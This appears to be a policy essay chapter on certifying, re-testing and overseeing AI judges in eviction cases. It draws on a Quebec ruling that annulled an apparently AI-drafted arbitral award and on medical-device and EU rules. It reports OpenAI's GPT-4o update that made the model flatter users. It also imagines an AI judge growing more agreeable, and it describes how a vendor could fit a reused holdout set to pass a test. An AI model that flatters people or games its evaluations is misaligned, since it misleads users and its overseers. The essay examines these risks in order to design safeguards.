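A legal system could skip certification and rely on courts to correct bad decisions one at a time. In *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) c. Santé Québec* (2026), for example, a care home operator had claimed about C$1.2 million from a public health agency for places it had kept available. The arbitrator dismissed the claim because the operator had given notice of the dispute years after a 90-day deadline. The Superior Court of Quebec annulled his decision.

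The court could not review whether the arbitrator had decided correctly, because Quebec law lets a judge annul an award only on a short list of grounds that doesn't include errors of law. The operator and its trade association won on procedural grounds. In his own reasoning, the arbitrator had relied on a handful of authorities, none of which existed as he had cited them. Several case numbers belonged to unrelated decisions. The court concluded that he had probably handed his decision-making to generative AI and failed to check the result.

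The court reasoned that the parties had chosen this arbitrator from a list of ten and were entitled to his judgment. It added that judges often discover a first impression was wrong by writing out their reasons, so an arbitrator who delegates the writing may lose that check. Gowling WLG's *Quebec court weighs in on AI use in arbitration* connects the ruling to the parties' right to be heard, which includes being heard by the person who decides. The court still allowed for research assistants, clerks and translation help. The South African award that Milo recalled survived because the parties in that case had agreed to let an assistant do substantive work.

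Wolters Kluwer's *ARIHQ v Santé Québec* describes what seems to be the first state court ruling to annul an arbitration award drafted by AI. The ruling is encouraging because the court needed no expert witness and no access to the software. But the award cited invented cases, which are about the easiest fault to find. Simson (2026), in *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions*, asks how anyone could detect too much reliance on AI without such obvious signs. An award with real citations and poor reasoning would probably have survived, because the court had no power to examine the reasoning.

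The arbitrator's result may have been right. The court noted that Quebec's Court of Appeal had already enforced a comparable notice clause in a construction contract. It annulled the award anyway, because checking the authorities properly might have changed the arbitrator's mind. It warned that the ruling wouldn't apply to every award with a wrong citation or some AI drafting, and that a court hearing an ordinary appeal might uphold a sound decision despite the same lapse.

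Ordinary appeals let judges correct legal errors, but only in the cases that reach them. Suppose an AI judge decides 20,000 cases a year, gets 5% of them wrong, and one in twenty of the people it wrongs appeals. Even if the appeal court corrects every error it sees, 950 of the 1,000 wrong decisions will stand. The Quebec parties had lawyers, a large claim and eight months to wait for a ruling, while a tenant facing eviction next week usually has none of these.

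Later review has one clear advantage over a certification test because it deals with real cases under real conditions. A legal system that uses AI judges will need such review whether or not it certifies them. But review can't replace certification, because many people will already have lost their homes by the time a pattern of errors shows up in appeals.

### Dividing the powers

No candidate in the table should hold all the powers of a certifying body. A workable arrangement for the county would split them like this:

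| Task | Who does it | What limits them |
|---|---|---|
| Set the non-inferiority margin and the cap on grave errors | The state legislature, after a public consultation | It sets them before any vendor applies |
| Approve the pool and supervise the random draw | A nine-member appointments commission | No group has a majority |
| Pay for the institute's permanent staff | The legislature, through a five-year grant | The amount doesn't depend on how many AIs pass |
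| Run the test, publish the results and issue the certificate | An independent institute | It follows the published plan and can't choose evaluators |
| Keep copies of the plan, the authorship key and the grades | The state auditor | The auditor can publish the results if the institute doesn't |
| Decide whether to use a certified AI | The county court | It can refuse, with written reasons, but can't use an uncertified AI |
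| Hear appeals against a certificate or a refusal | A three-member appeals panel | It can order a new test but can't regrade opinions |

The appointments commission could have two judges drawn by lot from other counties, two lawyers nominated by the bar, one member each from tenants' and landlords' organisations, and three experts in testing or statistics appointed by the auditor. Judges and lawyers would hold four of the nine seats, enough to explain what the work requires but too few to control the pool. Someone always has to choose the commission's members, and the best available protection is to divide that choice among several unconnected bodies.

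The vendor's payment for each test would go into the pool for evaluators and critics, as the contract already provides, not to the institute's permanent staff. The five-year grant would let the institute fail three products in a row without laying anyone off, and would make it harder for a government to punish an unwelcome result in the next annual budget.

The institute would have little discretion over whether to certify an AI. It may withhold a certificate from an AI that meets the published rule only for reasons listed in advance, such as a broken contract term or an uncorrected bias against one group of tenants. If an AI doesn't meet the rule, no official can grant it a certificate, even if the backlog is urgent.

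Setting up the commission, the institute and the appeals panel just for one county's eviction cases would be far too expensive. A state could set them up once and use them for every county and class of cases, and smaller states could share an institute. An institute that serves forty courts would also depend less on the goodwill of any one of them.

### Appeals against a certificate

The vendor, the court, and any organisation of tenants or landlords should be able to appeal within 60 days of publication. An individual tenant would rarely know about the test in time, so organisations have to be able to act for people who don't have a case yet. If the AI passes, it shouldn't start work until the 60 days are over and the panel has ruled on any appeal. During a two-month delay the county would receive about 3,300 cases, which human judges would decide as they do now.

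The appeals panel might consist of a judge from another state, a statistician and a lawyer who doesn't practise housing law. It would consider whether:

- an evaluator, a critic or a member of the commission had an undisclosed conflict of interest;
- the institute departed from its published plan;
- someone revealed which opinions were the AI's before the grades were final;
- the institute made an error in its calculations.

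The appeals panel would not consider whether the evaluators were right to find an opinion persuasive. Otherwise its three members could overrule the whole panel of evaluators, and vendors would concentrate on persuading those three. If the only fault is arithmetic, the appeals panel can correct it and change the result. For anything more serious, it should cancel the result and order a new test before different evaluators. The 60-day limit shouldn't apply to fraud or hidden conflicts, because a secret payment may come to light years later.

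In most countries the losing side could then go to an ordinary court, which brings the dispute back to judges. The statute can limit that court to questions of law and bar judges from hearing the case if their own court has applied to use the AI. It can't fully remove the problem, because a state's supreme court may have the last word and also oversee the whole court system, including its backlog.

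A tenant's appeal against her eviction has to remain separate from certification. If the landlord's lawyer argues that the AI's ruling deserves respect because the AI is certified, the appeal court should ignore the argument. The certificate concerns how the AI did on 120 other files, and the tenant is entitled to have a judge look at hers.

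## Re-certifying the AI judge when the model changes

A certificate is based on a test of one version of an AI judge, but software rarely stays the same for long. Suppose the county's AI passes in March and starts deciding evictions in June. In September its vendor adds a tool for calculating rent, in October the legislature changes the notice period, and in November another company replaces the underlying model. By December, no evaluator has read any opinions from the version that is deciding tenants' cases.

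### What the certificate covers

The certificate should list every part of the system that can change a ruling:

| Part | A change that could alter rulings |
|---|---|
| The model and its settings | The vendor trains the model further on recent evictions |
| The instructions it receives with each case | A new line tells it to keep opinions under two pages |
| The legal database | A new appeal ruling is missing |
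| The tools | The rent calculator starts rounding up part-months |
| The safeguards | The vendor switches off the check that sends confused files to a human judge |
| The class of cases | The court starts sending it commercial leases |

The database can't stay frozen, because the AI would soon be applying repealed law. For the database, the certificate should cover the procedure for adding new law and removing repealed law.

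It should also name any other program whose output the AI judge relies on. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, describes a hospital where one AI system estimates how risky an operation is and another uses that estimate to set a patient's alarms on the ward. An update that makes the first system more accurate can make the second less reliable, even though nobody has changed the second. The same could happen to an AI judge that reads another company's summaries of the court papers.

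### Updates that nobody announced

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and the model began to flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company didn't announce the update because it expected the change to be subtle. OpenAI finished the rollout on 25 April, realised by the 27th that something was wrong, and on the 28th began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

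The update's scores in OpenAI's own tests had generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update. It combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can reward agreeable answers.

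If an update made an AI judge slightly more agreeable, it might side more often with the party that argued more forcefully. It could still cite real cases and count the days correctly, so a test of those skills would miss the problem. After an update, the certifying body should therefore repeat the adversarial tests, including the one that swaps strong and weak lawyers. It should also test all the changes together and follow up when an evaluator senses a problem that doesn't fit the score sheet.

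Business customers can often choose a dated version of a model that the supplier promises not to alter, but suppliers eventually retire old versions. The digital fingerprint in the vendor's contract exposes a change only if the body can inspect the model's files. If the model runs on the supplier's computers, the body can have the AI decide the same 50 old cases every night. If an update altered 3% of rulings, at least one of the 50 would change about 78% of the time, and a weekly run of 400 cases would almost certainly reveal the update.

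From December 2027, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus, will require the provider of a high-risk system and its model supplier to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. The provision doesn't specifically mention updates, so a vendor should negotiate advance notice of them and the right to keep running the certified version until a new one passes.

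### When to test again, and how thoroughly

A full test for every correction to the rent calculator would be absurd. The seven legal evaluators alone cost $182,000, and a vendor that faced that bill for each repair would leave faults in place. The body can instead match the response to the change:

| Trigger | First response | When to go further |
|---|---|---|
| Routine additions to the legal database | Automatic rerun of old cases | Rulings change where the new law is irrelevant |
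| New instructions, settings, tools or training | Rerun, adversarial tests and a small blinded comparison with the certified version | The new version does worse or makes a new kind of grave error |
| A different underlying model | Full test | |
| A major change in the law | Human judges take the affected cases while evaluators read the AI's opinions under the new law | The opinions misapply it |
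| A shift in the caseload | Recalculate the win rate | It falls below the pass mark |
| A high rate of complaints or successful appeals | Outside lawyers read the cases | They confirm a pattern |
| The expiry date | Full test | |

The small comparison could use 72 fresh cases with three evaluators on each, as calculated earlier for a 10-point margin. It would take about 108 hours of reading and cost roughly $22,000.

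When the caseload shifts, the body can first reweight the win rates it already has for each type of case, without any new reading. In the county's example, the AI won 57% of comparisons in simple rent cases and 20% in cases about rare protections, and its weighted average across all case types was 53%. If legal aid lawyers start raising those protections more often, so that these cases grow from 2% to 20% of the docket while simple rent cases fall from 60% to 42%, the average drops to 47% although the AI hasn't changed. The 20% win rate comes from only 15 cases, so the body should then test more cases of that type.

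The complaint threshold has to allow for chance. The county decides about 1,670 cases a month, and if 2% normally lead to a complaint, it can expect about 33 complaints. It would see more than 50 by chance only about once in thirty years, so 50 is a reasonable threshold. But a landlords' association could organise 50 complaints in an afternoon, so someone should read the files when the count is high. Many wronged tenants will never complain, so a low count is only weak evidence that all is well.

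An expiry date is useful even if the AI and the law stay the same. Lawyers learn which arguments work on the AI, and the human judges it has to match may improve as they get better tools. Volokh suggested retesting every three years. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 44*, certificates from outside assessors last at most four years for the group of uses that includes justice, although AI for courts doesn't currently need such a certificate. Two years seems safer for a first certificate, since nobody has experience of how an AI judge's performance changes over time.

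### Twelve changed rulings in 400 old cases

Suppose the vendor rewrites the AI's instructions, and the new version rules differently from the certified one in 12 of 400 old cases. The certifying body should first run the certified version twice on the same files to see how often its rulings differ between runs. If they differ in ten cases, the 12 changes may mean very little. If they differ in only one, the new instructions probably caused most of the changes.

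The new instructions have then probably changed some rulings. Twelve in 400 is 3%, and the true rate could plausibly be from 1.6% to 5.2%. In a court with 20,000 cases a year, about 300 to 1,000 people would get a different result each year.

The legal evaluators should read all 12 cases with the full file and both opinions, without knowing which version wrote which opinion. This takes each evaluator 18 hours, at an hour and a half per case. They should say which result they believe is correct, mark any grave errors and look for a pattern. If ten of the 12 rulings switched from the tenant to the landlord, that is unlikely to be chance. If nine of the 12 cases concern repairs, the body should run the new version on many more repair cases.

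Reading these cases may uncover a fault, but 12 cases can't show that the new version is better. If the panel preferred the new version's ruling in eight of them, choosing the preferred ruling in each case by coin toss would favor the new version at least as often about 19% of the time.

The 388 unchanged rulings are weaker evidence for the new version than they seem. Both versions may be making the same mistake, or the new one may reach the same result for a worse reason, which would matter to a tenant deciding whether to appeal. Rerunning old files also doesn't test how the new version handles arguments that lawyers haven't made yet. And if the vendor has obtained the files, it may have trained the new version to repeat the old rulings.

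Evaluators should therefore also read a random sample of the unchanged cases, looking mainly at the reasons. If they read 40 and find no new grave error, as many as 26 of the 388 could still plausibly contain one.

When the law changes, some rulings should change too. If the legislature extends the notice period from ten days to fourteen, an AI that decides all 400 cases as before has probably failed to apply the new statute. Before the rerun, a housing lawyer should list the cases whose results should change.

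### Ten attempts at the same test

A vendor whose AI fails will want to try again, and it should be able to, because it may have fixed the problem. But if an AI that deserves to fail has a 5% chance of passing each independent test, its chance of passing at least once in ten attempts is:

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%

After 20 attempts, the chance of passing at least once by luck is 64%. The vendor may sincerely believe that each small revision has made the judge good enough to pass. It can also spread the attempts across ten states, so the public register of entries should be national.

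The county's contract limits vendors to one entry a year, so ten attempts would take years. Updates to a certified AI need a limit too, perhaps two small comparisons a year. After a vendor fails, the body could also require it to pass two tests in a row. A bad AI would do that only 0.25% of the time, but a good AI with an 80% chance of passing each test would pass both only 64% of the time. The body could instead lower a bad AI's chance of passing each test from 5% to 0.5%. This would keep its chance of passing at least once in ten attempts at about 5%, but each test would need nearly twice as many judgments.

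### How a vendor can fit cases it has never seen

The 40% figure assumes that each attempt uses new cases. If the body reuses its held-out cases and reports a score each time, the vendor can learn about those cases from the scores without reading any of the files.

A vendor could submit 20 versions of a worthless AI to be scored on 100 old cases with known correct results. Each version picks winners arbitrarily but always decides the same file the same way. By luck, some might score 54 and others 47. The vendor could then build a final AI that lets all 20 versions vote on each case, reversing the vote of any version that scored below 50. On average, this AI would get about 64% of the 100 cases right, and with 100 versions it would get about 79%. It would still be right only half the time on new cases.

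Real vendors would do something less crude, such as keeping each revision that raised the score, but some of their improvement would be just as false. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, warn that this can happen easily whenever people choose their next analysis after seeing the result of the last one. They propose a reusable holdout. Applied to an AI judge, it would work like this:

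1. The vendor has a set of practice cases, and the body has a secret set of the same kind.
2. The body scores each new version on both sets.
3. If the two scores are close, the body reports only the practice score, so the vendor learns almost nothing about the secret cases.
4. If they differ by more than a threshold, the body reports the secret score with a little random noise added. The noise makes it harder to work backwards to individual cases.
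5. Each report of this second kind uses up part of a fixed budget. When the budget runs out, the body retires the secret cases.

The method suits questions with right answers that software can score, such as whether the AI calculated the rent correctly on thousands of files. It would be a poor fit for the persuasion test, because evaluators would have to read two sets of opinions for every version, and the noise could hide the result of a test with only 120 cases. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) mentions Blum and Hardt's related method for competition leaderboards, which releases a new score only when it clearly beats the previous best.

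Simpler remedies will usually be enough. Each full test should use fresh cases, since the body has to publish the win rate and tell the vendor which faults it confirmed. The body should report only pass or fail on the 400 cases it reruns after updates. With a pass mark of 70, all 20 of the worthless versions would almost certainly fail, and the vendor couldn't tell which had scored better. The vendor still needs to know what went wrong, so the body can show it a few of the failed cases and then replace them.

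### Approving changes in advance

Makers of medical AI also want to improve their products without a new approval each time. Since December 2022, a US statute has let them agree on future changes with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in a predetermined change control plan. The maker of an approved device needs no supplemental application for a change that is consistent with an approved plan (statute text on FindLaw).

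The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) calls for a description of the planned changes, the method for developing, validating and introducing them, and an assessment of their impact. The FDA reviews the plan as part of the application to sell the medical device. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, note that some modifications still require a new submission.

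The EU's AI Act requires a provider to assess a system again after a "substantial modification". The European Commission's text of *Article 3* defines this as a change that the provider didn't foresee or plan in its initial assessment and that either affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters its intended purpose. For systems that keep learning in use, the Commission's text exempts changes that the provider determined in advance and documented.

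The main difference is who checks the plan. In the United States the FDA does, but a provider of AI for European courts assesses its own system, so it decides which changes it has foreseen. Schnurr notes that providers can choose how broadly to define the initial assessment. A vendor could list "periodic replacement of the underlying model" in its documents, then argue that a completely different model was a planned change. In June 2026 the Commission was still preparing guidelines, and it was unclear whether such a replacement was a substantial modification. A court can also become a system's legal provider unexpectedly, since anyone who substantially modifies a high-risk system can become its provider. A county court that rewrote its AI's instructions might become responsible for the whole system.

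The US statute has another rule worth copying. Makers bring many medical devices to market by showing that they are substantially equivalent to existing ones. According to the text published by GovInfo, a maker may compare its device only with the version of the existing device that the FDA cleared or approved, before any changes under a plan. Without such a rule, quality could decline in steps too small to notice. Suppose an AI judge's opinions persuade evaluators in 68% of cases, and each update lowers that rate by two percentage points. A small comparison with the previous version would rarely detect the drop, but after five updates the rate would be 58%. The body should therefore always compare a new version with the one that passed the full test.

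The FDA's approach suits the county better because an outsider approves the plan. The county's plan could allow weekly additions to the database, repairs to tools and small changes to the instructions, with a limit on how many old rulings may change. It should never allow a new underlying model. But the county would have a harder job than the FDA. A medical AI's reading of a scan can often be checked against a biopsy, whereas people have to measure any change in how persuasive an AI judge is.

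Under EU product guidance that Schnurr describes, a maker also needn't repeat tests on aspects of a product that a modification doesn't affect. This works for a machine when the change is new paint, which doesn't affect the brakes. It is riskier for a language model, because further training on rent cases could also change how the model treats disabled tenants.

### When the evaluators change

An AI judge's win rate can also rise because its readers have changed. People who read AI summaries at work every day may come to find that style clear and authoritative, or may tire of it. Judges who draft with AI may start to write like it. No one appears to have measured any of this in people who grade judicial opinions.

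The body can look for such drift by giving each new panel some pairs of opinions that an earlier panel has already graded. Suppose the 2027 panel preferred the AI in 50% of its judgments on 30 of these anchor pairs, and the 2029 panel does so in 62%. With seven legal evaluators on each panel, a gap of up to about 14 points could be chance, so this 12-point gap could be too. Doubling the number of pairs would lower that threshold only to about 13 points, because most of the uncertainty comes from the evaluators' personal tastes. Having 14 evaluators grade the pairs each time would lower it to 10 points, and having 28 would lower it to 7. The body should therefore ask members of the pool who aren't on the panel to grade the anchor pairs too.

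If the gap is real, the body shouldn't simply subtract it from the AI's score, because the new panel may be right. The pairs in which one human opinion contains a known legal error can help explain the gap. If the 2029 panel spots those errors as often as the 2027 panel did but likes AI prose more, habituation is a plausible explanation. If it spots them less often, the body should train or replace the evaluators before anyone relies on their votes. The body should also retire any anchor pair whose answer depends on a law that has since changed.

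An evaluator's standards can also drift within a single test. They may be stricter in the first ten hours than in the last ten, so each evaluator should read the pairs in a different random order.

Rotating evaluators protects them from vendors but loses what they have learned. An evaluator who noticed in 2027 that the AI miscounted notice periods over public holidays won't be on the panel in 2029. The body should keep a record of confirmed faults and give it to the critics, who can serve in several tests because they don't vote. Evaluators shouldn't see the record, because they could use it to work out which opinions were the AI's.

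### Suspending a certificate

Article 44 of the EU AI Act offers a model for handling a certified system that no longer meets the requirements. The outside assessor must suspend, withdraw or restrict the certificate, in proportion to the problem, unless the provider fixes the problem by a deadline. The assessor must give reasons, and the provider can appeal.

The institute that issues certificates in the county would have these powers. If the AI mishandled only subsidised housing, the institute could return those cases to human judges and let the AI decide the rest. If an update changed rulings across the docket, the institute should suspend the new version immediately, and the court could go back to the certified one if someone had kept it in working order. A deadline for repairs makes sense when an opinion is hard to read, but not when a known fault could make a tenant lose her home before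 the vendor fixes it.

An appeal shouldn't delay a suspension, but the appeals panel should rule on the appeal quickly, perhaps within two weeks. The county receives about 385 eviction cases a week, so suspending the AI judge when no older version works would soon create a backlog. If the court has let most of its housing judges go, it will be under strong pressure to ignore a fault. It should keep enough judges to handle urgent cases for several months, or have an agreement to borrow them.

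### Cases that a faulty version decided

Suppose an update makes the AI count the notice period from the day the landlord posted the letter instead of the day the tenant received it. Nobody catches the mistake for five months, during which the AI decides about 8,300 cases. The mistake could have affected perhaps 250 of them, those where the notice was only just long enough.

The court can find those cases only if it has recorded which version, instructions and database produced each ruling. It should pause any of those evictions not yet carried out. The certified version can then decide all 250 cases again, and a human judge can read every case that comes out differently, along with a sample of the others. The court should write to the losing party in each of the 250 cases, restart the time limit for an appeal from the date of that letter, and charge no fee for the appeal. If the court waited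 for tenants to complain, it would miss most of them, since few would know how the AI had counted the days.

Some mistakes can't be undone. If another family has moved into the flat, a judge may have to award the evicted tenant money instead of returning the flat to her. The court should also correct the eviction record that makes it hard for her to rent elsewhere. The vendor could pay into a compensation fund as a condition of certification, so that a tenant wouldn't have to sue the vendor herself.

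A general decline in quality is harder to correct. If a version is found to be five points less persuasive than the average judge, nobody can identify which rulings were wrong. Reopening all 8,300 cases would also take away results that thousands of people won fairly and have relied on. A longer period for appeals is a reasonable compromise. Bias falls in between, because the court can run each file again with a different name or address and have a judge review the cases where that changes the ruling.

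A version that the institute never approved raises a different problem, because even its correct rulings came from a judge without a valid certificate. Under the de facto officer doctrine, US courts often uphold the acts of a person who appeared to hold an office, even if the appointment later proves defective. But in *Ryder v. United States* (1995), the Supreme Court gave a new hearing to a man who had objected in time to his judges' appointment. A tenant can't object to an update that nobody has told her about. The law that permits AI judges should therefore give anyone who lost before an uncertified version a new hearing on request, with a time limit that starts when the court informs them.
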